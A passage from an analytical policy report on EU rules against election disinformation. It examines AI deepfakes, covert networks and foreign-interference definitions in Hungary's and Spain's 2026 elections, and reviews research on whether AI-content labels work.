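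On the afternoon of 2 December, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), which cited Agora's research for the Green group in the European Parliament. The ten sites had drawn more than six million visits from the EU in October. Only one, governed by Estonian law, seemed to have gone. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green MEP who has been targeted with deepfakes, compared the ban to a speed limit without speed cameras. One day is too short a time to judge the ban, but the operators had known for months when it would take effect. Ireland, where several of the largest technology companies have their EU base, had set up its AI Office only five months earlier.

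Legislators could not easily extend the ban to other fakes of candidates. Consent works as a test for sexual images because nobody has a legitimate interest in making them of an unwilling person. If every AI picture of a politician required consent, politicians could veto satire and criticism. The EU still relies on the marking duty and the DSA's risk duties to deal with, for example, a realistic Grok picture of a candidate taking a bribe that is posted on X. The Commission has yet to decide a case against X under those risk duties.

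## Hungary's 2026 election and the definition of foreign interference

Hungary elected a new parliament on 12 April 2026, after a campaign in which nearly every side alleged foreign interference. Journalists reported a Russian plan to keep the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, in power. Orbán's party, Fidesz, accused the EU and Ukraine of interfering. The US vice president, JD Vance, came to Budapest to support Orbán and blamed Brussels for interfering. The international observers' *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (ODIHR, 2026) described the government's claims of foreign interference as unsubstantiated.

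Orbán lost after 16 years in office. The Tisza party, led by former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won a two-thirds majority. Political Capital's *Citizen Election Report* (2026) put turnout at a record 79.56%.

The Commission expects very large services to counter foreign interference in elections, but the DSA does not define the term. This mattered in Hungary because most of the manipulation that researchers found came from inside the country.

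### The Rapid Response System in the campaign

The Rapid Response System is part of the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, and its participants open it for a limited period around an election. For Hungary, 44 signatories decided on a Friday to open it the following Monday, 16 March, according to ANSA's *EU activates system to combat online disinformation ahead of Hungarian elections*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it would run until a week after the vote, the Irish news site Gript reported.

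Under this procedure, a participating fact-checker or civil society group alerts a platform to a post, an account or a suspected network. The platform then checks what was flagged against its own rules and decides what to do. Hungary's media regulator and Digital Services Coordinator, NMHH, wrote in its post-election report that neither the Commission nor the national coordinators take part in this exchange. Voters, candidates and parties cannot use the channel either, and have to rely on each platform's ordinary reporting tools.

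Regnier named Meta and TikTok among the participating platforms. Fact-checkers in Ireland had also used the system to alert YouTube and LinkedIn. X, which has left the Code, does not take part. Its absence mattered less in Hungary than it would elsewhere, because X had only about 790,000 monthly users there, compared with 8.5 million for YouTube. But one of the Russian campaigns that researchers identified ran on X, so nobody could flag it through the system.

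It is harder to establish what the participants flagged in Hungary. They do not share their alerts with the national regulator, and they publish a report only afterwards. The reports on the Hungarian campaign were not available when NMHH wrote its own report. Without them, neither critics who say the system worked against Fidesz nor defenders who say it was useful can show that they are right.

The best-known complaint of the campaign came before the system opened. In January the Budapest branch of Fidesz posted an AI-generated video on Facebook in which a girl waits for her father, a Hungarian soldier, while his captors execute him at the front. In the caption, the branch called this a nightmare that Brussels was preparing to make real. Many people reported the video to Facebook, which left it up. A party chairman wrote open letters asking the regulator, NMHH, to act. NMHH replied that it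 could not order any platform to remove a post, and that it could not supervise Meta because the company is established in Ireland.

### Who made the AI videos

The most detailed account of AI in the campaign comes from Lakmusz, a Hungarian fact-checking site. Its work is the basis of *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026) by EDMO, the EU-funded network that includes EDMO Ireland. Lakmusz found AI throughout the communication of Fidesz and its allies, and much less in the opposition's.

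Most of the videos were obvious fiction. The National Resistance Movement, a group close to Fidesz, drew millions of views with its clips. In one, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen phones Magyar and orders him, in Hungarian, to send money to Ukraine. The clip was also posted on Orbán's Facebook page. One of the movement's founders was a candidate on the Fidesz list. Lakmusz decided not to fact-check videos like these because few viewers would take them for real, though it noted that experts warn such scenes can still stir strong emotions.

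A smaller number of AI videos and images could have fooled people. In October 2025 Fidesz's campaign director, Balázs Orbán, posted a realistic AI video in which Magyar described pension plans he had never proposed. The pro-government outlet Ripost published an AI image of a Ukrainian van that the authorities had stopped while it was carrying cash and gold. The image exaggerated the amount of money and made the arrested bank staff look like gangsters. A Fidesz politician, Balázs Hidvéghi, shared an AI video, with a small AI label, of a Tisza politician saying a sentence that pro-government media had already distorted.

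On the opposition side, Lakmusz found one media outlet that ran an AI video campaign against postal voting for Hungarians abroad, repeating the main message of the Democratic Coalition.

AI often added little to older methods. One of the National Resistance Movement's videos combined an invented scene of forced enlistment with a real clip of a Tisza politician, edited so that he seemed to call for conscription. A platform that looked only for synthetic content would miss the edit, which was the more misleading part.

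The war videos do not seem to have persuaded Hungarians. Demeny and Krekó (2026) report in *Orbán's Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story* that the share of Hungarians who perceived a threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026. The survey figures cannot separate the videos' effect from that of the rest of the campaign, so fear might have fallen further without them.

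### Hidden networks and forbidden advertisements

TikTok publishes monthly figures on the covert networks that it removes. NMHH collected those that concerned Hungary.

| Removed in | Run from | Political direction | Accounts | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Hungary | For Fidesz | 95 | 131,342 |
| December 2025 | Hungary | For Fidesz | 28 | 18,247 |
| February 2026 | Hungary | Against Tisza, with AI-generated posts | 107 | 37,070 |
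| February 2026 | Ukraine | Against Orbán and other European politicians | 45 | 47,114 |
| March 2026 | Hungary | Against Tisza | 91 | 246 |
| March 2026 | Hungary | Against Fidesz, with AI-generated profile pictures | 62 | 1,452 |

Five of the six networks operated from Hungary. The only foreign one worked against Orbán, and TikTok's description does not show whether anyone in the Ukrainian government was involved. The four networks that favoured Fidesz had about 187,000 followers in total and the other two about 49,000, though some people may have followed several accounts. These figures cover only the networks TikTok found. Lakmusz also tracked a pro-government network on TikTok that kept replacing its deleted accounts with new ones, according to EDMO's *Orbán has been defeated, but what comes next?* (2026).

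On Facebook, the National Resistance Movement spent at least 24 million forints (about €62,000) on political advertisements in the month after Meta's ban on them took effect. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* examined 121 advertisements from a single page, all of which Meta had classified as political and removed. The page's operators republished the same material by the next day in 96% of cases, so their advertising stayed almost continuously visible for 50 days. Meta treated each advertisement separately and did not appear to respond to the repetition.

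Another Facebook profile, created on 30 March with a photograph of a Russian man, spent at least 1.9 million forints (about €5,000) on pro-government videos and reached nearly 7 million users. The photograph does not show who paid, because either a Russian agency or a Hungarian one using a stolen picture could have run the profile.

Researchers linked some campaigns to known Russian groups. Three of them used newly created fake news sites to smear a priest critical of Orbán and two Tisza politicians, without any real evidence. A group called the Gnida Project attributed these to Storm-1516, a Russian operation. Facebook advertisements carried two of the three stories to around 100,000 users, but mainstream media did not pick them up. A bot network known as Matryoshka posted on X in English and found hardly any audience in Hungary.

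EDMO concluded that the Russian campaigns had reached far fewer people than domestic disinformation. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory cites experts who put the domestic share at 90% or more. Nobody has a complete list of disinformation to calculate this from, so the figure is best read as the experts' judgement.

### What counts as foreign interference

The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, describes foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) as a manipulative, intentional and coordinated pattern of behaviour, mostly not illegal, that threatens or could harm values, procedures and political processes. Those responsible may be state or non-state actors, including their proxies inside or outside their own territory.

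This definition guides analysts but creates no duty for platforms. Neither the DSA nor Hungarian law gave the regulator, NMHH, the power to identify disinformation or foreign interference. It has asked for clearer rules, possibly a new law, on which authority should do so.

Three examples show how much can depend on each element of the definition. In the first, a foreign state's bot network posts fake news videos. In the second, a domestic party publishes a deepfake of an opponent, like Balázs Orbán's video of Magyar. In the third, a citizen reposts a foreign state's material, for instance a Hungarian who shared a 26 March article in which the Russian state agency TASS repeated claims that the EU had introduced digital censorship before the vote.

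| Element | State bot network | Party's deepfake | Citizen's repost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | Yes, it hides who is speaking | Yes, it invents a statement | No, if the person believes it and posts openly |
| Intentional | Yes | Yes | The sharing is, but there is no intent to deceive |
| Coordinated | Yes | Only if several accounts or pages work together | No |
| Mostly not illegal | Usually lawful, unless it breaks sanctions or other law | Depends on national law | Usually lawful |
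| Foreign actor or proxy | Yes | No, unless someone abroad directs it | No |

The bot network clearly meets the definition. The deepfake falls outside it mainly because it is domestic, although a voter who believes it is just as badly misinformed. The repost meets almost none of the definition's elements, but foreign propaganda depends on people like this citizen to spread. A platform that removed the bots and left the repost up would be applying the definition correctly.

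The words "mostly not illegal" describe what FIMI is usually like, so the definition covers both lawful and illegal behaviour. The subject is so sensitive because a platform acting against FIMI will often be acting against lawful posts.

"Proxy" is the hardest word in the definition to apply. Fidesz and the Russian government shared a hostile view of Ukraine, but a shared message does not make a party the agent of a foreign state. Showing that it is one would take some evidence of payment, instruction or joint planning, and the definition does not specify how much. Péter Krekó, a Hungarian political analyst, described Orbán's relations with Moscow as "open Russian cooperation" rather than covert interference. The Record's *TikTok removes covert networks ahead of Hungary vote as disinformation concerns grow* took his remarks from The New York Times.

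Vance's visit also falls outside the definition because it was open. A foreign government made a deliberate, planned attempt to help a candidate, but everyone could see who was speaking. His rally may well have influenced more voters than the Matryoshka posts did. A Commission official's public criticism of a national government falls outside the definition too, because it is equally open.

The origin of suspected interference is often unknown. *Regulatory Challenges & Gaps in Addressing Systemic Platform Abuse* (Sessa, Miguel Serrano and McNamee) describes 107 TikTok accounts that impersonated Polish presidential candidates and parties. It leaves open whether they were a case of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), because the researchers could not tell who ran them. Democracy Reporting International found 735 such accounts in five elections between 2024 and 2025. TikTok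 removed 78.9% of them after the group reported them, without having to determine whether they were foreign.

### Why platforms look at behaviour

TikTok could act without finding out which government, if any, was behind the accounts, because platforms mostly enforce rules against impersonation and coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Evidence of hidden coordination might include accounts created on the same day, identical posts made within seconds of each other, or a shared device.

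This has a clear advantage in elections because TikTok could remove networks that attacked Orbán and networks that attacked Magyar under the same rule, without its staff having to take a position on Ukraine or pensions.

The rule does not cover people who act openly. Fidesz posted the execution video from its own page, and Balázs Orbán posted the false Magyar statement under his own name. It also does not cover real supporters who share a party's posts on request, as long as they don't hide who they are. The Facebook profile with the Russian man's photograph might also fall outside the rule if it was a single fake account, although Meta has separate rules for those.

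Enforcement is uneven even where the rule applies. EDMO reported that researchers collected more than 257,000 comments, from just over 12,500 users, on 19 live sessions that Viktor Orbán held on TikTok in late March. Large numbers of the comments were identical or nearly so and appeared within short periods. The researchers saw this as a way of burying discussion and making the prime minister look popular. The activity continued through the last weeks before the vote, which they took as a sign that TikTok had not met its DSA duties. That conclusion goes a little far, since one failure in one country does not prove a breach, but the Commission could add this sort of evidence to its open case against TikTok.

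### The legal test for foreign sponsors

The EU's regulation on political advertising takes a different approach. In the three months before an election, companies may provide political advertising services only to sponsors who declare that they belong to one of three groups:

- EU citizens
- citizens of other countries who live permanently in the EU and may vote in that election
- organisations established in the EU that nobody outside it ultimately owns or controls

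A publisher can apply this test by asking for a passport or a company register extract, without judging manipulation, intent or truth. The test defines "foreign" as foreign to the EU, so a French company may sponsor an advertisement in a Hungarian campaign, but an American or Russian one may not. The influence from Brussels that Fidesz complains about would not count as foreign.

The rule's precision limits its reach. It covers only advertising, so it does not apply to the bot network's free posts or the citizen's repost, and it does not stop a Hungarian party from advertising a deepfake. It also depends on the sponsor's declaration, and a sponsor who hides an advertisement's political purpose will not make one.

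In Hungary the sponsor rule had little chance to work on the largest platforms. Liberties' *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026) reports that the major platforms suspended political advertising in the EU in response to the regulation. Advertisers on Facebook therefore had no lawful way to declare themselves, and those who got round the ban made no declaration. The sponsor rule exists to prevent cases like the Storm-1516 stories that reached Facebook users through paid advertisements. The volume of political advertising did fall after the ban, a real effect in a country where Fidesz had spent exorbitant sums by European standards.

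### Operation Overload and the limits of attribution

Operation Overload is a pro-Russian campaign that produces fake news reports and sends many of them to fact-checkers and newsrooms, apparently to waste their time or to prompt debunkings that spread the stories further. Many researchers treat it as the same operation as Matryoshka, though the names come from different groups. In Hungary, suspicious email accounts likewise sent Lakmusz many of the Matryoshka posts.

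AI has made this cheaper. Before the German election of February 2025, the operation used AI-generated audio and the names of real media organisations, government agencies and universities to spread claims about terrorist threats and corrupt politicians. Sessa and colleagues counted 48 accounts on X that posted these claims and over 6,000 bots that amplified them. The operation has doubled its output since late 2024, to an average of 2.6 fabricated items a day, according to Digital Watch's *AI fake news surge tests EU Digital Services Act*.

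Attributing such a campaign takes three steps, each less certain than the one before. Researchers first use the accounts' timing, shared videos and common amplifiers to show that they belong together. This can be close to certain, because anyone with the data can repeat the check. Next, they match the campaign to earlier ones by its methods, such as using the same fake logos, telling the same kinds of story and writing to fact-checkers. A copycat could imitate all of these, and AI tools make imitation easier. Finally, they have to establish who pays for the campaign or gives the orders. Public posts rarely show this, so it takes leaked documents, financial records or intelligence.

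For this reason, "pro-Russian" is a safer description of Overload than "run by the Kremlin". Lakmusz was similarly cautious about the fake sites that targeted Magyar. The Record noted that Lakmusz pointed to similarities with operations researchers had linked to Russia, but offered no direct evidence of Kremlin control.

A claim can also come to seem more certain as reports repeat it, even without new evidence. Sessa and colleagues say that they relied on their partners' attributions and did not have the original data. EDMO's brief likewise relies on the Gnida Project for Storm-1516 and on a collective called Antibot4Navalny for Matryoshka. Neither practice is careless, but the same attribution in three places may come from one piece of research.

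Strong attribution matters legally when the actor is under EU sanctions. Sessa and colleagues cite Doppelgänger, a campaign of cloned news sites run by the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian company. Before Poland's 2025 election, researchers used X's DSA tool to report Doppelgänger posts, which had more than 1.2 million views. X answered that the posts broke no rules. Nobody seems to have reported the German Overload posts to X, although a public alert had described them.

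### The charge of censorship

The main Hungarian critic of the EU's approach was MCC Brussels, a think tank that grew out of a college endowed by Orbán's government. In March, MCC Brussels (2026) objected that reports of Russian interference relied on anonymous sources and that public debate confused satire, propaganda, misinformation and foreign interference with one another. It warned that such claims could discredit an election in advance and said that weakly supported claims had already been used to cancel a vote elsewhere, clearly referring to Romania.

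Much of this criticism is justified. The public could not check the reports of a Kremlin team in Budapest, and EDMO itself judged that the Russian campaigns had limited impact. MCC Brussels was less convincing when it dismissed concern about AI fakes as a moral panic that Lakmusz had helped to create. Lakmusz described most of the AI videos as easy to recognise, and it mainly blamed domestic politicians, whose posts anyone could look up.

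Critics also attacked the Rapid Response System. XpatLoop's *Facebook Blockade?* (2026) reported that Csaba Dömötör, a Fidesz member of the European Parliament, called it a "Facebook blockade". Brussels Signal's *EC launches DSA crackdown on ‘disinformation’ ahead of Hungary elections* (2026) said the mechanism let Brussels require platforms to act. NMHH's account contradicts that claim, and the regulator, whose president took office under Orbán, had no obvious reason to protect the Commission. Platforms can ignore alerts, as they often did in the Irish campaign.

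Fidesz politicians also claimed that Facebook was suppressing their posts. Fact-checkers disputed this, and Meta said it had placed no restrictions on Orbán's accounts and removed none of his posts. If anything, the execution video that stayed online and the advertisements that returned within a day suggest that Meta was too lenient with Fidesz. TikTok did remove more accounts that favoured Fidesz than opposed it, which could reflect either bias or a larger number of pro-Fidesz networks. Outsiders would need TikTok's data to tell which.

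A second complaint was that many of the organisations allowed to flag posts receive EU money. MCC Brussels doubted that they could be neutral about a government in conflict with the EU. Funding does not prove that any alert was wrong, and MCC's own origins raise the same question about its judgement. But the suspicion is hard to dispel because the alerts are secret. Gregory Szilvay, a writer at the conservative Hungarian weekly Mandiner, wanted to know who was checking posts, which ones disappeared and why. Nobody, including NMHH, could have told him during the campaign.

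### The case from the US Congress

The most heavily documented attack came from the Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee, which had subpoenaed technology companies for their correspondence with EU officials. The committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), published on 3 February, argues that the EU's voluntary codes were never voluntary and that they changed what Americans can say online.

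Some of the committee's evidence is strong. In 2023 Google staff wrote internally that they did not "really have a choice" about joining these initiatives, and that the Commission largely drove the agenda. The committee counted more than 90 meetings under the disinformation code between late 2022 and 2024. According to an internal TikTok document, a 2024 update of the company's worldwide rules, which covered misinformation that undermines public trust, was mainly meant to comply with the DSA. A law that makes companies reduce risks from lawful speech tends to produce stricter rules, and a company with one global rulebook applies them everywhere.

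The committee's best example is a letter that the EU commissioner Thierry Breton sent to Elon Musk in August 2024, before Musk's live interview on X with Donald Trump, then a candidate for US president. Breton warned that he would make full use of the EU's tools if the content caused problems in Europe. The Commission said Breton had sent the letter on his own initiative. That is a poor defence, because a company that receives such a letter cannot know whether the other commissioners agree with it.

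Other parts of the committee's case are weaker. It cites "populist rhetoric" and "political satire" as lawful speech covered by a handbook that an EU forum gave to companies. As its title shows, the handbook deals with borderline content related to violent extremism, and it has no role in the Rapid Response System. The committee also treats Commission officials' questions to platforms about policy changes as pressure. That may sometimes be fair, but regulators also ask such questions to find out what companies are doing. The evidence on whether the code is voluntary is mixed, since the Commission did not fine X for leaving but can hold a company's unexplained refusal to join against it.

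The committee had little evidence about Hungary itself. Two days before the vote, its chairman, Jim Jordan, and another Republican, Chris Smith, wrote to the Commission that, according to public reporting, it "may be engaged" in similar activities there (Kyiv Independent, *US lawmakers allege European Commission interference, censorship ahead of Hungary election*, 2026). The Commission denied it. The European Conservative's *EU Online Censorship Poses “Systemic Threat” to Elections, Report Says* later cited the committee's findings as proof of influence on nine European elections, including Hungary's. The committee's February report cannot support the claim about Hungary because it came out more than two months before the vote.

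The other side has also overclaimed. EDMO said the people who exposed disinformation played an important role in Orbán's defeat, alongside a weak economy, corruption scandals and the war in Iran, but it offered no way to separate their contribution from the other causes.

### Vague standards and rights of appeal

Legal scholars have made a narrower objection that does not depend on anyone's motives. Martin Husovec of the London School of Economics has argued that the DSA lets the Commission demand content-neutral measures but not decide which lawful speech is unacceptable. CELE's complaint that the 2024 guidelines left "disinformation" undefined points to the same problem. If the Commission can fine a company for tolerating too much of something no law defines, the company has reason to remove more than it needs to.

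Content neutrality only partly answers this objection. Rules against fake accounts and hidden networks are neutral in Husovec's sense, but an alert that a post is false is not, because someone has judged the post's content, even if the platform makes the final decision. The Rapid Response System carries alerts about both deceptive behaviour and false content. Its participants could answer much of the criticism by using it mainly for hidden networks, impersonation and false information about how to vote, where the facts are easiest to check.

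Under the DSA, users can also contest a platform's decision, including one that only reduces a post's reach. If the platform rejects the complaint, they can go to an independent dispute body or to court. These rights matter in practice, since the vast majority of formal DSA complaints to NMHH concerned restricted or closed accounts. But an appeal that succeeds after polling day does little to help a candidate. A platform that removes a post after an alert may also cite only its own rules, so the user might never learn about the alert.

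American pressure on the DSA may now change. Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections of November 2026, and Jordan will lead a smaller party group in the House, according to *Will a New Congress Ease the Pressure on Europe’s Digital Regulations?* (Jahangir and Jackson, 2026). The European participants could address the complaint about secrecy without waiting for Washington. Within weeks of each vote, they could publish every alert with the organisation that sent it, the platform's decision and the rule the platform applied, leaving out only the names of private individuals.

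## Spain's 2026 election and the evidence on whether the measures work

On 5 October 2026 the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, dissolved parliament and called a general election for 29 November, giving platforms eight weeks' notice. Spain was among the first EU countries to vote nationally after the AI Act's labelling duties began in August. For generators already on the market, the duty to mark AI-generated content started three days after the vote.

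### A campaign about vote-rigging

The most common falsehood of the campaign was that the government would steal the election. Spanish fact-checkers and news organisations pooled their work in an alliance called Comprobado, which a fact-checking foundation coordinates, according to Fundación Maldita.es' *Comprobado 29N reúne a medios y verificadores para combatir la desinformación* (2026). By election day the alliance's members had published 300 articles. More than 80 covered alleged fraud in the postal vote, the vote from abroad or the count, and more than 40 covered images, statements or endorsements attributed to candidates, Martín Lorenzo reported in *29N* (2026) for the fact-checking unit of the news agency EFE.

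Most of the fraud claims did not rely on AI. One was that the technology company Indra had altered the count, although Indra only transmits provisional results that polling stations send it. Another misrepresented real photographs of cardboard boxes in Spanish consulates. The Supreme Court had provisionally suspended the votes of people who had gained nationality under a law for descendants of Spaniards, and had ordered their envelopes to be stored separately without specifying a container.

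According to EU DisinfoLab, the fact-checker Newtral examined nearly 1,200 TikTok videos about the election and found fraud claims in one in five, with a surge in the last week of the campaign. On X, Maldita.es' *¿Y el "pucherazo"?* (2026) found at least 1,612 posts over 57 days that used the Spanish terms for vote-rigging or electoral fraud in connection with the election. More than half came in the last two weeks. The ultraconservative campaign group Hazte Oír published at least 78 of them, several with links to petitions on its website. One petition, which demanded the suspension of voting from abroad, had over 53,000 signatures.

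Claims of vote-rigging were circulating before the campaign. *El 'pucherazo' en las redes* (Navarro Sorolla and Pérez Galindo, 2026), an analysis for the public broadcaster RTVE, covers more than 50,000 messages on the subject from before and after the election was called. Pro-Russian media also took up the theme. By the day before the vote, the Spanish pages of Pravda, a network of propaganda websites, had carried 102 items with the word "fraud" or "vote-rigging", according to Maldita.es (*Más de 100 contenidos llevan la palabra "fraude" o "pucherazo"*, 2026). But Hazte Oír is Spanish and campaigns openly under its own name, so its posts would not normally fall under the EU's definition of foreign interference or platforms' rules on hidden networks.

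### What AI added

Two days after Sánchez called the election, Maldita.es' *La campaña de la IA ya ha arrancado* (2026) described about ten AI-made videos depicting election fraud. In one, a postal worker takes an old woman's envelope, shreds it and drops a vote for Sánchez's Socialist party into a sack. In another, a man in an Indra vest sorts Socialist votes into a bag, and in a third, a party worker collects ballots that rise out of graves.

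Three accounts had shared the videos. Their owners described themselves as digital or AI creators, and some called the work humour or satire. Most of the videos carried an AI label or a note from the creator, but some were already circulating in WhatsApp groups, where such notes easily get lost.

Even if everyone obeyed the labelling law, viewers of these videos could still believe the message that postal votes get stolen. A label corrects only the belief that a camera filmed the scene, and viewers already know that ballots do not rise out of graves.

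Candidates were also targets. Someone used AI to show Ada Colau, who led the list of the left-wing Frente Amplio, singing and dancing to a viral song. An AI-altered image showed a banner with a slip of the tongue by Alberto Núñez Feijóo, the conservative candidate. Someone also replaced the song in a video of Sánchez dancing, so that he seemed to be dancing to "I'll Dance on Your Grave" a few kilometres from the site of a train crash that had killed 46 people. That edit was probably the cruellest of the three, and anyone with a basic video editor could have made it.

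Qué!'s *Deepfakes en la campaña electoral del 29-N* (2026) also reported invented postmen and fake opinion polls before the official campaign opened on 13 November.

### A coordinator without powers

Spain chose its competition authority, the CNMC, as its Digital Services Coordinator, but designation alone does not give an authority the power to investigate or fine. In November 2025, Maldita.es (2025) complained that parliament had still not passed the necessary reforms. The CNMC's president appeared before a parliamentary committee that December to discuss a bill containing them (Congreso de los Diputados, 2025). In June 2026 the government was still looking for votes, and the conservative People's Party was blocking the change, according to Qué!'s *La renovación de la CNMC* (2026). Parliament was dissolved in October, so the bill must probably start again, because bills in Spain normally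 lapse with the parliament.

The CNMC could still talk to the companies. On 4 November it held a round table where Google, Meta, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, Wikimedia and X explained their election measures, according to Europa Press' *Google, Meta, TikTok o X exponen ante CNMC medidas para mitigar riesgos* (2026). The Board's toolkit recommends round tables to coordinators. Holding one requires no legal powers, but the companies must be willing to attend. X took part although it has left the disinformation code.

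As EU DisinfoLab wrote, Spain's coordinator, the CNMC, lacked the powers to press platforms to act. Even with those powers, it would not have had much more leverage over the fraud videos, because many of them were lawful and the Commission enforces the duties on systemic risks.

The missing powers matter more for the routine work around an election. A coordinator gives organisations in its own country trusted flagger status, and platforms must prioritise their reports of illegal content. The coordinator also passes on users' complaints. A candidate who reported a defamatory deepfake could turn to the police and the courts, but Spain had no functioning body to follow up on how the platform handled the report.

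Sánchez's government ran into the same limit in November, when it called for a temporary suspension of TikTok in Spain over child abuse material on the app. Politico, cited by EU DisinfoLab, reported that the threat conflicted with EU rules. The material was a serious matter, and prosecutors took it to court. But a government that could suspend a social network three weeks before seeking re-election would face suspicion whatever its reasons, which is a decent argument for leaving such decisions to someone outside the country.

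### How much election falsehood comes from AI

None of the Spanish totals separates AI-made items from the rest. Some counts from other elections do, but each uses a different unit.

| Vote | What researchers or platforms counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament and French elections, 2024 | Viral AI fakes or AI-assisted disinformation | 11 |
| UK general election, 2024 (outside the EU) | Same, by the same researchers | 16 |
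| Irish presidential election, 2025 | AI-made items that EDMO Ireland flagged to platforms | 26 |
| Hungarian election, 2026 | Hidden TikTok networks with AI-made posts or profile pictures | 2 of 6 |
| Spanish election, 2026 | AI videos about postal-vote fraud in the first two days | About 10 |

The 2024 figures come from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its services during major elections that year, including the European one. Meta calculated that figure itself, and convincing video was much harder to make then.

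The counts in the table don't show a trend because they were made in different ways. The researchers in 2024 counted only fakes that went viral, EDMO Ireland counted whatever its staff noticed and reported, and the Spanish figure covers one theme over two days. A closer search in one country can easily produce a larger number than a less thorough search across a continent.

Samples of fact-checks mislead for other reasons as well. EFE's fact-checkers argue that the volume of their corrections is proportional to the volume of falsehoods online, because their method gives priority to the most numerous and viral messages. That is a reasonable defence of the finding that fraud claims dominated. It works less well for AI, where the choice of what to check introduces a bias that could point either way:

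- Fact-checkers skip what they consider obvious fiction. The Hungarian site Lakmusz did not check the most popular AI videos of that campaign, so they would not appear in a count of its articles.
- A synthetic clip can be quick to disprove, for instance when a generator's watermark is visible. A vague claim that "the census is rigged" takes days of work, so AI items may be overrepresented among finished articles.
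- An article counts once, whether ten thousand people or five million saw the falsehood. Several members of an alliance may also write about the same claim.
- Some articles correct nothing. Comprobado's total includes pieces that explain how a part of the voting process works.

Keyword searches pick up posts that dismiss talk of vote-rigging along with posts that endorse it, because both use the same word. Outsiders also cannot see what circulates in private WhatsApp groups.

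In 2024, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University reviewed 78 political uses of AI that Wired had collected from elections around the world, and found no deceptive intent in half of them. For the deceptive ones, they judged that somebody could have made similar content cheaply without AI. The Sánchez video fits that argument. The argument is less persuasive for the fake RTÉ bulletin in Ireland, since a convincing double of a well-known newsreader used to require a studio and an impersonator.

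To make a sound estimate, a researcher would draw a random sample of the political posts shown to users in a country, weight each by its views, and check which were false and which were made by AI. Newtral's review comes closest because it covered TikTok videos rather than corrections. But only the platforms hold the view counts for a whole country, and they have not published such a sample for any of these elections.

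### Whether platforms label AI content

In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported a labelling test in which it uploaded 516 AI-made posts to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled about 30% of them correctly. Google and Meta often failed to label even content made with their own generators.

The Washington Post ran a smaller test the same month. Its journalists made a fake video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, left the signed metadata in the file, and uploaded it to eight platforms. Only YouTube showed viewers any notice, and it put the notice in the video's description, where few people look. One video is a tiny sample, but in this test OpenAI had marked the file and the other seven platforms did not pass that information on to viewers.

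Both tests took place before the AI Act's transparency duties began, and repeating them could well give better results now that more companies mark their output. But the Act still does not require platforms to look for those marks.

Most of the Spanish fraud videos did carry a label, but their makers had applied it themselves. They presented themselves as AI creators and had no reason to hide it, whereas the journalists uploaded their material without a disclosure to see whether the platform would notice. The high labelling rate among the fraud videos therefore doesn't show how often AI content is labelled when its makers would rather not disclose it.

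The Spanish labels also can't be credited to the AI Act, because TikTok and Meta already required users to label realistic AI content under their own rules. Two of the three account owners might have had a duty to disclose under the Act, but only if they regularly earn money from their videos and so count as deployers. Separating the Act's effect from that of the platforms' rules would require comparing similar accounts before and after August 2026, preferably including some outside the EU.

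### What labels do to belief

In most experiments on labels, researchers recruit people online, show them posts, and randomly assign who sees a label. They then ask participants how much they believe the post and whether they would share it.

Labels help a little against misleading images. In two experiments with 7,579 Americans, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, Chloe Wittenberg, Adam Berinsky and colleagues compared labels that described how an image was made ("AI-generated") with labels that warned it could mislead. Every label lowered belief in the claim that came with the image. But labels that only mentioned AI, the kind the AI Act prescribes, had little effect on people's stated willingness to engage with the post.

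An AI label can also reduce trust in true content. In a 2024 study of 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi put an "AI-generated" label on news headlines. People found the labelled headlines less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants seemed to assume that AI had done all the work, and their distrust shrank when the label described a smaller role for AI.

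Following the law might therefore put an honest party that animates an accurate chart with AI at a slight disadvantage to a dishonest one that ignores the duty and isn't caught.

Labelling a written argument as AI-generated may not make it less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. The message moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Some participants read that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some got no information about the author. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much the message persuaded them.

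That result is the best available evidence for judging the Spanish ballot videos, although it concerned text. A viewer who already suspects the government of cheating can accept that AI generated the shredder and remain suspicious. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky found something similar with video. Many participants who watched a deepfake of a person confessing to wrongdoing still relied on what they had seen, despite a warning that this particular video was fake.

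### What labels do to everything without one

When some content carries a warning, people may take the rest as safe. Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and colleagues called this the implied truth effect and measured it in 2020 with fact-checkers' "false" labels. Without any labels, participants said they would share 29.8% of false headlines. When only some of the false headlines were labelled, participants said they would share 16.1% of the labelled ones and 36.2% of the unlabelled ones.

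The label "made with AI" is less certain to have the same side effect. It doesn't indicate whether content is true, so its absence should imply less. But if voters do come to trust unlabelled content, and platforms label only 30% of AI content, most fakes would gain credibility. At low labelling rates, the side effect might even outweigh the benefit. Nobody has measured this in an election, and it should worry regulators more than it seems to.

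In two survey experiments by John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow, general warnings about political deepfakes did not help people recognise manipulated videos but made them more likely to disbelieve real ones. This helps politicians caught on camera, who can call the recording a deepfake and expect some voters to agree.

The participants in these experiments were mostly American or British. They answered questions about single posts and said what they would share, without actually sharing it. The effects are probably smaller in a real feed, where a person scrolling in a hurry may not notice a label at all. But a voter who sees the same label hundreds of times may learn to use it better than someone who sees it once in a survey.

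### Whether the DSA changed what platforms do

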